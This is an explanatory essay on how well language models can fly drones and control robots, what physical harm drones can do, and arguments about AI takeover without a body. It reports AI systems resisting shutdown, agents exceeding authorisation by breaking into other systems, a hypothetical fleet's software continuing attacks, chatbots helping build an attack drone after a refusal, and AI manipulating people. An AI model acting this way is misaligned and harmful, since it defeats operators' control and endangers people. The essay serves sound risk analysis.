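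Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) reports that a robot dog controlled by a language model interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Researchers disagree about whether such results reflect self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. According to Thorstad, some models in Palisade's earlier software tests resisted even explicit orders to allow shutdown, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorisation during tests, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems.

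If a drone's software blocks the operator's stop button, the aircraft keeps flying whether the software is trying to finish its patrol or to preserve itself. The dispute over motives matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cause is unclear instructions, operators can write better ones, but if a model resists clear orders, they need a separate termination receiver or some other stop that the software can't block.

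Of the four conditions, designers can most reliably remove the software's ability to affect the operator's control of the drone. They can decide which files a language model may edit and which radio settings it may change, but they can't easily find out everything it has learned about operators.

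## Can an AI model fly a drone or work a robot?

Some AI programs already fly drones about as well as the best human racers, but they can do nothing else. Large language models have far broader knowledge, including of what an operator is, but are much worse at moving machines. They are improving quickly, and they can also write fast programs to control machines in ways they can't themselves.

### Programs that learned to fly

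In robotics, a policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. In August 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described in *Nature* a policy called Swift, the first to win races against human champions with a real drone. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for getting closer to the next gate and penalizing it for crashing. Because real drones never behave quite like simulated ones, the team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how it differed from the simulation, and trained the policy further in a corrected simulator.

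On the drone, one program found the gates in the camera picture and combined this information with motion sensor readings to estimate the drone's position. The policy used this estimate 100 times a second to choose the thrust and rate of rotation. A flight controller then turned those choices into motor speeds.

Swift raced three champions, one at a time, over three laps of a 75-metre indoor course. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the humans. In its ten losses, it hit the other drone four times, hit a gate four times and was slower twice. The humans could also hit something and keep flying, but Swift's training didn't cover that.

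Swift had learned to fly only one course, in one hall. In April 2025, 14 autonomous teams raced at an event in Abu Dhabi on a track they had not designed. The winner, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, then beat three former world champions in a knockout contest. Its drone reached 95.8 km/h using a single forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional flight controller. At the next Abu Dhabi event, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat the fastest autonomous drone over a series of races.

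Machine-learning programs have also flown a fighter jet. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programs flew it on 21 test flights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

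The programs controlled the turns, climbs and changes of speed that bring one jet behind another. They fired no live weapons. Pilots on board could switch the software off at any moment, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not reveal who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the programs' progress also depended on a lot of human work between flights.

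Swift learned from rewards, like the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, but its inputs were its own motion and the position of the next gate. It had no information about the people running the race and no way to affect them. An AI trained to fly a fighter jet must also track an opponent, which brings it a step closer to Hamilton's drone, but nothing DARPA has published suggests that the training simulator included the commanders who could end the flight. Skill at flying doesn't make either program more likely to resist its operators.

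### Claude and the robot dog

A language model, by contrast, can read a robot's manual, write code for it and explain what an operator does, but nobody has trained it to keep a machine upright. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ran in August 2025 to see how much a model could help people work a robot. The company randomly split eight of its researchers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four, and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a robot dog and one day to make it fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's hand controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally with nobody steering.

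The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The other team believed a false claim online and gave up on the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave them a hint. Without that hint, the gap would probably have been wider.

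Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The closest anyone came to being injured was because of a human miscalculation. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot was following that command when an organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

Two teams on one day are a very small sample. The participants also used Claude daily at work, so the four who worked without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

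Anthropic repeated most of the tasks in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that, over three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.1, which had helped the first team, couldn't connect to the robot without human help.

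The comparison is with beginners, and a robotics engineer would have beaten both teams. The tasks, which involved connecting to sensors and processing their data, also suited a model that can read documentation in seconds and write working code on the first attempt.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot around behind the ball, but it pushed too clumsily to bring the ball back. A person nudging a ball watches how it moves and adjusts the next push. Opus 4.7 couldn't do this well enough, and neither could the programs that the human teams wrote, although people succeeded with the hand controller. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and better tools, but this hasn't been shown yet.

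### Too slow to balance

A legged robot needs constant corrections to stay on its feet. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude plays robotics* that this takes roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested could give 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

A simple model shows what happens in between. Treat a standing humanoid robot as a rigid pole with its weight at height h. If nothing corrects it, a small lean θ₀ grows with time t as

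θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is gravity and cosh is a function that starts almost flat and then climbs steeply. For a robot with its weight 0.7 metres up, √(h/g) is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of 1° is still 1° after 12 milliseconds, so the next correction can be tiny. After one second it is about 21°. A model that gives 0.4 commands a second would send its next command after 2.5 seconds, by which time the robot would be on the floor.

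Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while each model worked out its next move, to see how well the models could balance a robot if they were fast enough. They were still poor at it. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated robot dog balanced by commanding its motors, but it couldn't make the dog stand up from the ground. No model ever got a humanoid to its feet.

A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't have to balance, so speed matters less. In simulated kitchens, models controlled an arm and gripper to attempt tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often, but a mistake at any later stage could still ruin the attempt.

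The models got these results using the most difficult means of control. Berman and colleagues tested several other ways of connecting a model to a robot, and the method often mattered as much as the model.

A model that is too slow to control a robot dog's legs directly can instead write a control program in advance, which then reacts quickly by itself. Several models wrote programs that kept the simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stability. A model can also train a policy, a narrow model that controls the robot, by choosing the rewards and the training conditions. Given four hours, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies for making a legged robot stand up.

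A language model can also supervise a policy that somebody else has already trained. For the robot arm, the policy took camera images and a written instruction and proposed each movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. Every model did far better this way than by controlling the arm directly. On tasks the policy already knew, however, every model made it perform worse than it did alone. Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the study, overrode it too often. But on three new tasks that the policy always failed by itself, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of attempts. Supervision therefore helps most when the policy faces a task it hasn't learned.

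The models steered a robot dog by setting only its speed and direction, while a trained gait policy moved its legs. Across eleven navigation tests, the best model scored 54 out of 100. The models often worked out what to do but couldn't locate things precisely. A compass reading helped every model tested, and on ten kitchen tasks, a cursor that reported the distance to an object raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

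Trials with a real robot dog produced the same kinds of mistake. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to one side, then walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors by sight, whatever help it had. A model that can't tell which corridor it is in has trouble carrying out any plan, harmful or not, that requires it to move around.

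### A drone brings its own reflexes

A quadcopter also needs constant correction, but its flight controller handles that, so a language model never has to balance the aircraft. The model can send a destination or a speed every few seconds, and a drone that can hold its position will hover while it waits. In this respect, a cheap drone is easier for a language model to control than a humanoid robot without a balance program.

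The wait still limits how fast the drone can safely go. The distance it covers without a new decision is

blind distance = speed × time between decisions

Berman and colleagues found that a model usually needed 5 to 15 seconds to respond when given one or two pictures. A drone moving at 1 metre per second would travel 5 to 15 metres in that time, which is longer than many rooms. Swift, flying at 100 km/h and making 100 decisions a second, travelled about 28 centimetres between decisions.

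A test with a car shows the same limit. In September 2026 three researchers connected language models to a Toyota Corolla in a car park, with a human at the wheel ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, was the first to finish their course of cones, on its second attempt. It took 5 minutes 22 seconds to cover 134.7 metres, according to Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*, an Israeli news report. That is about 1.5 km/h, well below walking pace. In another model's run of about 190 seconds, the car moved for only 31 seconds and was otherwise stopped until the model made its next decision. Some models also refused at first to control the car. One of the researchers said dedicated driving software will remain the practical choice for the foreseeable future, because it is faster and cheaper and has far more experience of real roads.

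Writing the program beforehand avoids the wait for drones, as it does for robot dogs. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes an early example, in which an AI model wrote all the code for a drone's command station, including mapping and mission planning. The station ran on board a real drone in flight. People still decided what to build and tested it. Models have also become better at the mathematics of working out a drone's position, speed and orientation from its sensor readings. Holder, in *drone bench*, asked models to write code that does this. The Claude 4.5 models knew most of the concepts but made one or two crucial errors and failed to find them, and the 4.6 models did clearly better.

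In this arrangement the general model is on the ground, rather than aboard the drone as in most stories about rogue drones. If a language model writes a program for following a person and the drone carries only that program, the drone has a detector and a steering rule. Like the software reported from the Zaporizhzhia drone, the program contains nothing that represents an operator. Any plan against the operator would have to come from the model on the ground, through the code it wrote or orders it sent later.

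### Drone-Bench

The most thorough test of language models with drones is Drone-Bench, by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests what AI systems can do when they run things in the real world. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* explains that the goal is to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a small quadcopter. Andon Labs split this into five parts:

- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a map of its obstacles.
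- Localize: work out from the drone's camera where it is on the map.
- Navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it.
- Detect: find the chosen person in the video.
- Follow: keep that person in view, at a steady distance, as they move.

The model writes code for each part, and Andon Labs tests the code in a simulator. Andon Labs staff, who know AI well but aren't full-time roboticists, set the pass mark by writing their own versions with the help of AI coding tools. They showed that these versions worked together on a real drone. A model passes a part if its code does at least as well as theirs.

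Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every part. Claude Fable 5 did best, and its best runs passed every part except the map, where it reached about 47% of the standard. It sometimes checked its work in ways nobody had set up for it. In one attempt, it used the lines of grout on the floor to work out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees.

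Andon Labs then tried Fable 5's code on the real drone. The code detected and followed a person noticeably better than the human team's code. But errors in its map led to errors in the drone's estimated position, and the drone flew into a wall that the code had misidentified as a doorway. The drone never managed to move between rooms by itself.

Anthropic calls the map "the missing piece" and expects the whole task to become feasible once a model can make one. That is plausible because the other parts already work, but parts that work separately can still fail when combined. If five parts each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole task works 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each works 99% of the time, the whole task works 95% of the time. On a real drone the failures aren't independent, because a bad map causes errors in every part that relies on it, as the collision with the wall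 showed.

Those passes were also each model's best result out of ten runs, which can hide many failures. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of at least one success in ten runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the standard on only three of the five parts. Anthropic estimates that typical performance trails the best by about six months, meaning that Fable 5 now does consistently what earlier models did only occasionally at the start of 2026. The typical run matters more to someone who needs a search-and-rescue drone to work every time, but the best run may matter more to someone who can afford to crash several cheap drones.

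The test was also limited, because the drone flew slowly on one office floor with few people, and nobody tried it in a crowd or in the wind. Anthropic is studying its own models and has reasons to stress their abilities, since it sells them and publicly warns about powerful AI. However, Andon Labs ran the tests, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark. World Journal's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language report that relays the news site SFGATE, quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who says that the company doesn't build weapons and wants the public to know what AI can already do. Some critics suspect that this explanation is a distraction.

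Later models have closed most of the gap. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark. The World Journal reports that both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored above 90%, almost as well as the human team's code. The two reports don't quite agree and may use different scores, so it is safer to conclude that Astra has roughly matched the human team than that it has beaten it. A video of the demonstration shows a drone recognising a man, following him from room to room and firing a small mock projectile at him. El Colombiano's *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI does not offer flying a physical drone as a feature of Astra. Andon Labs connected the model to the drone.

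Anthropic argues that passing such a test will bring a new danger. As long as models make many mistakes, keeping a person in control saves money by preventing crashes. Once a model does as well as the human team, the person only adds cost, and companies and armies will want to remove them. The same pressure shortens the time a reviewer gets to approve a strike.

### Hands are harder than wings

A drone has an advantage over a robot with hands because it can do many jobs without touching anything. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test in which nine models directed a simulated humanoid while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the newest version of Astra, GPT-6.2, came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts.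 The next model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57.5.

All nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. They did much worse when they had to pick things up. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Every model that got a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. Seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

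These are simulations, and the balance program handled the part that language models fail at, as a flight controller does on a drone. The results come from a different tester and newer models, and they fit Berman and colleagues' finding that moving a robot around is much easier for these models than handling objects.

Better control software can improve a robot's performance even when the AI model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. New controls let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without waiting for a fresh response each time. With these, it succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes, and the average computing cost of an attempt fell from about $164 to $13.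 Ten attempts is a small sample, but the differences in time and cost are large. A test with poor controls can therefore underestimate what a model could do with better ones, and an evaluation may be out of date within a few months even if the robot's model hasn't changed.

### When journalists tried it

NBC News reported on a consumer drone costing about $100 that used facial recognition to follow a person around a house, flying through doorways and around lamps. Publicly available AI models had written its software. OODA Loop's summary of the report, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, describes the flight as "(mostly) human-free" and connects it with a new evaluation of public models. That evaluation may be Drone-Bench, in which case the report illustrates the same result in a home but doesn't independently confirm it.

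The other test went much less smoothly. Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with no engineering background, spent 11 months testing whether chatbots could help him make an autonomous attack drone, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026). He used a harmless stand-in for any weapon. All four chatbots he tried eventually helped. One refused when he described plainly what he wanted, but he later got some of that help anyway.

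In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Smith describes the results of his attempt. Software that recognised and tracked a moving target worked on its own after a single day. Getting a machine into the air took months, several crashes and paid help from people who knew drones. In July 2026 it flew well under his control, so he let it fly a programmed route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, traced the route and returned to within a few feet of its takeoff point, but it came down so fast that it smashed on the ground. Smith concluded that it had followed its instructions for latitude and longitude but "had no sense of what altitude meant".

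Smith never tested the tracking software and the autonomous flight together, so his test doesn't show whether a chatbot can give a beginner a working autonomous weapon. One reporter's failure is also weak evidence of what a patient hobbyist or an electronics student could achieve with the same help. The models' refusals did little to stop him, but wiring, broken propellers and the behaviour of a real aircraft held him up for months. A chatbot couldn't see that he had put a wire in the wrong place. Starting with a ready-made drone, as Andon Labs did, avoids most of that work, which is one reason its drone followed people through an office while Smith's crashed beside its launch site.

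## How much physical capability does harm take, from one injury to a war?

The drone in Andon Labs' test couldn't get from one room to the next by itself, but a drone can injure someone without tracking its own position, as long as it hits them hard enough. Larger harms require more, mostly supplies and human work rather than better software.

### One person

The energy of a moving object depends on its mass m and its speed v:

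E = ½ · m · v²

Britain's lightest class of drone weighs under 250 g and flies no faster than 19 metres per second (68 km/h), according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Requirements for a class C0 Unmanned aircraft system*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets the same top speed for the next class up, whose drones must either weigh under 900 g or transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head on impact.

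*Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets two limits on how badly a drone flown over people may injure someone it hits. A Category 2 drone must cause less injury than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but bars flights over open-air crowds. The rules also cap a small drone's speed at 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres per second).

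| Drone | Energy at 19 m/s | Energy at 44.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 250 g | 45 J | 250 J |
| 900 g | 162 J | 899 J |

At the lower speed, the 250 g drone carries three times the Category 2 figure and the 900 g drone carries 11 times that figure. These ratios overstate the likely harm, because a rigid object gives up all its energy, while a plastic drone bends, breaks or glances off. ASSURE, a university research group, ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 types of drone, using crash-test dummies and later human cadavers. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, applies those results to the DJI Phantom 3, a camera quadcopter, in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), which explains its rules. In one orientation, the Phantom had to strike a head with 176 joules to do as much harm as the rigid object did with 15 joules, and with 298 joules to do as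 much as the rigid object did with 34. If the 900 g drone behaved the same way, it would just pass the stricter test at 19 metres per second and fail both tests at 100 miles an hour.

Small changes in the angle of impact greatly changed the energy transferred, so a safe result at one angle doesn't guarantee one at another. Industry groups told the FAA that its limits were too cautious, while New York City worried about infants and elderly people. The lightest American class of drones, up to 0.55 pounds (250 g), has no energy limit, only a ban on exposed rotors that would cut skin. Boeing wanted an energy limit added, but the FAA preferred a rule that a pilot could check by weighing the drone.

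On 21 December 2024, one of about 500 drones in a Christmas light show in Orlando, Florida, seriously injured a child. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the operators had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths, and the whole show was rotated by 7°, enough to move a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The rotation left the geofence too close to the audience, and the operators had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of their usual 1.

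The drones collided as they moved into their first formation, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, though the software had not targeted him. He needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*, and his family told FOX 35 Orlando that it was heart surgery. Each drone weighed 989 g and, ignoring air resistance, would have 176 joules of kinetic energy after falling 18 metres, so an ordinary fall from show height could do serious damage.

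A heavier machine can kill at much lower speeds. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, climbed into a storage rack at a Michigan casting plant. He was investigating a malfunction, according to Judge Sullivan of the state's appeals court. A one-ton robot that fetched parts from the rack kept working and struck him in the head, killing him instantly. This was reportedly the first time a robot killed a person, according to *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023), which also describes a similar death at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981.

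A jury ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay Williams's family $10 million. The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A one-ton machine moving at one metre per second has about 450 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times as much as the 900 g drone at 19 metres per second. The robot needed no information about Williams to kill him, but a sensor that stopped it when someone entered the rack might have saved him.

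### What a warhead adds

In these accidents, all the harm came from the machine's own motion. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, some 26,000 times the kinetic energy of the 900 g drone at 19 metres per second. A drone can't make up that difference by flying better. The explosive comes from a factory, and people shape it into a warhead, fix it to the drone and arm it.

Very large drones are a partial exception. The six-tonne Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb had crossed Croatia at 700 km/h, and at that speed its kinetic energy alone was 113 million joules, equal to about 27 kg of TNT. But someone had to build, fuel and launch it too.

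### The chain behind a strike

Guidance gets most of the attention in arguments about autonomous weapons, but it is only one of the jobs behind a drone strike.

| Link | How far machines do it in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Partly: machines make most components, and some assembly lines are highly automated | Assemble many of the drones, make the explosives, find the parts |
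| Transport | Partly: ground robots carry some supplies near the front | Load, drive and guard the shipments |
| Arming | Very little: a safety device may hold the warhead inert until launch | Fit the payload and prepare it for use |
| Launch | Partly: some boxes can open and release a drone on command | Place the drone, load the box and usually give the command |
| Guidance | Mostly: software keeps the drone stable, navigates and steers the last stretch | Choose the target in most strikes |
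| Replacement | Very little: software can process the orders | Nearly all the physical work of making and delivering the next drone |

Ukraine's drone production gives an idea of the effort a war takes. The country built 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), which puts American output at 100,000 combat drones a year. First-person view (FPV) drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Ukraine's army received 3 million of them in 2025, according to the defence minister, cited in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025), which averages about 8,200 a day.

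Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary by a factor of two. In April the defence ministry's target was more than 7 million, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). In June President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country would make about 10 million that year, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A month later he said it was already producing at a rate of 10 million a year and that the next goal was 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Most independent estimates are only 5 to 6 million, including boats, according to the Kyiv Post. Some of the gap may be the difference between what factories could make and what they do make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, for example, claims capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones a year.

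Automated assembly still accounts for a tiny share of Ukraine's drone production. Online.ua's *German-Ukrainian enterprise to produce 10,000 drones by 2026* describes a German-Ukrainian factory in Germany as Europe's first fully automated line for Ukrainian drones. The factory planned to deliver 10,000 drones in 2026, which is at most 0.2% of the total if Ukraine makes at least 5 million.

FPV drones still need crews despite better guidance. Near the front, a typical crew has a pilot, someone who navigates or watches through another drone, and a third person who prepares the drones and their explosives. If a crew of three flew ten drones a day, using up the 2025 supply would take about 820 crews, or 2,500 people, on duty every day. Relief crews, drivers, technicians and factory workers would multiply that number. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's dedicated drone branch, said in 2025 that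 the branch made up about 2% of the armed forces. Late that year, it began a campaign to recruit 15,000 more people.

Ground robots are taking over part of the transport. The Ukrainian army received nearly 15,000 of them in 2025, three times as many as the year before, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Ukraine's General Staff says it is replacing personnel with these robots and that annual production has reached tens of thousands (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The same article also says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, so both sides depend on a constant supply of new machines.

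### A fleet that people stop servicing

Suppose the people who service a drone fleet all stop work at the same moment, and the software wants to continue the attack. The most attacks it can make is

maximum attacks = S + R · b

where S is the number of single-use drones already in the air, R is the number of reusable drones in the air, and b is the number of bombs each of those still carries.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 has 900 single-use drones, 40 of them flying, and 100 reusable bombers, 10 of them flying with two bombs each. The flying drones can make at most 40 + 10 × 2 = 60 attacks. If 30% succeed, the middle of the range that Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies for piloted drones, 18 will hit. The true number would probably be lower, because many drones of this kind can't finish an attack without a pilot.

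The other 950 drones do nothing. Those in crates have no batteries or warheads fitted, and the software can't unpack them, however well it chooses targets. The ten bombers land or fall when their batteries run out, so the attack ends within about an hour, though a few armed drones waiting on the ground might stay dangerous for longer, as mines do.

If people had already put 200 of the single-use drones, armed and charged, in automated launch boxes that the software could open, the maximum would rise from 60 attacks to 260. People would have armed and placed the drones days or weeks earlier, when they could not know what the software would do, so their work would no longer act as a check at the time of the attack.

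A charging station alone would not let a drone keep attacking indefinitely. Police forces and power companies already use docks from which a camera drone takes off, films, lands and recharges with nobody on site. A drone carrying two bombs could use such a dock to fly again, but once it had dropped both, it could not bomb anything else unless the dock could also reload it. Wear would limit the camera drone's flights. At 20 flights a day, a battery good for 400 charges would need replacing after 20 days, assuming the mains power stayed on and no propeller broke first.

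A fleet like this is therefore most dangerous in the first hour, and how dangerous it is depends on how many armed drones people left ready to launch. To do more harm than those drones can, the software would have to get people to resume the work, for instance by deceiving or paying them, or find machines that could replace them at every step.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with drones that lorries had carried deep into Russia. The SBU hid the drones in wooden cabins on the lorries and opened the roofs by remote command. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, far beyond the range of any small quadcopter flying from the front.

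Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took one year, six months and nine days from the start of planning. That is almost five days of preparation per drone. According to press reports, agents brought the equipment into Russia and prepared it there, and drivers transported it, apparently without knowing what they were carrying.

The software had a smaller role. It kept the drones stable, and the SBU said that when some lost their signal, artificial intelligence completed the flight along a planned route to a target people had designated. This doesn't make them autonomous weapons under the Red Cross wording, because people had chosen the targets. The SBU has an interest in making its technology sound advanced, and outsiders can't check how many drones finished on their own.

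The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. US officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of those. Russian officials said the attack damaged aircraft but destroyed none. If the American estimate is right, Ukraine hit one aircraft for roughly every six drones, and each of those aircraft was worth far more than all 117 drones together.

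Drones in storage can attack if people have turned the storage into a launcher and parked it beside the target. The damage was large because agents had found a way to get cheap drones within a short flight of irreplaceable bombers, and better drone software could not have put them there.

### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

Researchers usually use "swarm" to mean drones that exchange information and adjust to one another, though people often use it for any large group of drones. The Orlando show wasn't a swarm in the researchers' sense, because each drone was meant to follow its own stored path. Most of the hundreds of Shaheds that Russia sends on a single night don't form a swarm in that sense either.

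Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, argued in a 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He reasoned that they could cause mass casualties and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He acknowledged that swarms are a less dependable deterrent than nuclear weapons, partly because they are vulnerable to bad weather and electronic attack.

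Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons would make mass killing possible without a large army. Each rifle needs a soldier to fire it, but a few people could launch as many self-targeting weapons as they could afford. In 2017 he helped present *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which tiny drones kill students and politicians, and in a 2021 BBC lecture he said a shipping container could hold a million lethal weapons.

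In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. A drone swarm could qualify without resembling a bomb, but only if its effect were comparable.

After the film appeared, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to slaughter civilians or that terrorists could obtain them in large numbers. He also pointed out that the film showed no defences, although even a simple net can stop a very small drone. Russell and three colleagues replied that a mass market would let many groups obtain the weapons, and that nobody had demonstrated an effective defence against large numbers of them.

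The claim about a million drones in a shipping container is possible only on generous assumptions. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each drone would have 67 cubic centimetres, a cube about 4 cm on a side, with no room for packaging, chargers or a way out. Toy quadcopters of that size fly for only a few minutes, so someone would have to bring the container very close to the intended victims.

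The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how many drones it takes to do harm at a larger scale. Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian drones had hit more than 800,000 verified targets in 2026 and contributed to about 167,000 Russian soldiers being killed or seriously wounded, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*, which notes that the figures are hard to check. The claim dates from around the middle of the year, and half a year's production was between 2.5 and 5 million drones, so Ukraine built between 15 and 30 drones for each casualty. The ratio is crude because many of those drones were scouts or interceptors, many hits were on equipment, and soldiers in trenches are harder to reach than people in a street.

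If the claim is even half right, drones have already caused casualties on the scale people associate with weapons of mass destruction. But that took an army about six months, with a national industry supplying it, while a nuclear weapon can do it in seconds. Russell argues that software could shorten the time by removing the pilots. The evidence on coordination supports him, since a 2024 light show in Shenzhen flew more than 10,000 drones at once.

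Getting armed drones ready takes longer. If one person needs five minutes to unpack, arm and place a drone, preparing 100,000 takes more than 8,300 hours, or about a thousand people working an eight-hour day. A state could find that many people, but a small group probably couldn't, and would struggle to hide the attempt. If factories ship the drones already armed, in boxes that open on command, most of that work moves to the factory. Arms makers already know how to pack missiles in sealed launch tubes, so a government that wanted such a weapon would mainly have to pay for it.

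A city at peace would have almost none of the defences Ukraine relies on. Walls and closed windows would still stop many very small drones, though a blast or a cloud of gas could get past them. For now, the evidence supports Russell on guidance and the sceptics on everything that happens before launch, at least when the attacker is not a state.

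## Could an AI cause physical harm without a body of its own?

The software running the imagined drone fleet had only an hour of attacks left when its crews walked out, and it couldn't assemble the parts in its warehouse. To carry on, it had to get other people to do the work or take over machines that somebody else kept running. Some writers on AI risk think a capable program could do both from a data centre, with no drone or robot of its own. Others think it would fail as soon as it needed a factory or a few thousand workers.

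### The argument that a body isn't needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, they list ways such a system could act on the world. It could pay people, trick them, blackmail them or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their gangs from prison. On the internet it could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can. It could take over robots, or companies might give it control of theirs. It might need only a couple of helpers with access to a biology laboratory.

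The argument is hard to refute because only one of these channels has to work. Blocking robots, for example, doesn't prevent blackmail. But a list of possible first steps doesn't show that any of them leads to a catastrophe, and the real examples given are mild. In one, language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another, an AI-written notice drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. People ran the website that published the notice, and the worst result was a disappointed crowd.

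Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a version of the argument that doesn't need superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so its owner could use the same computers to run a great many copies:

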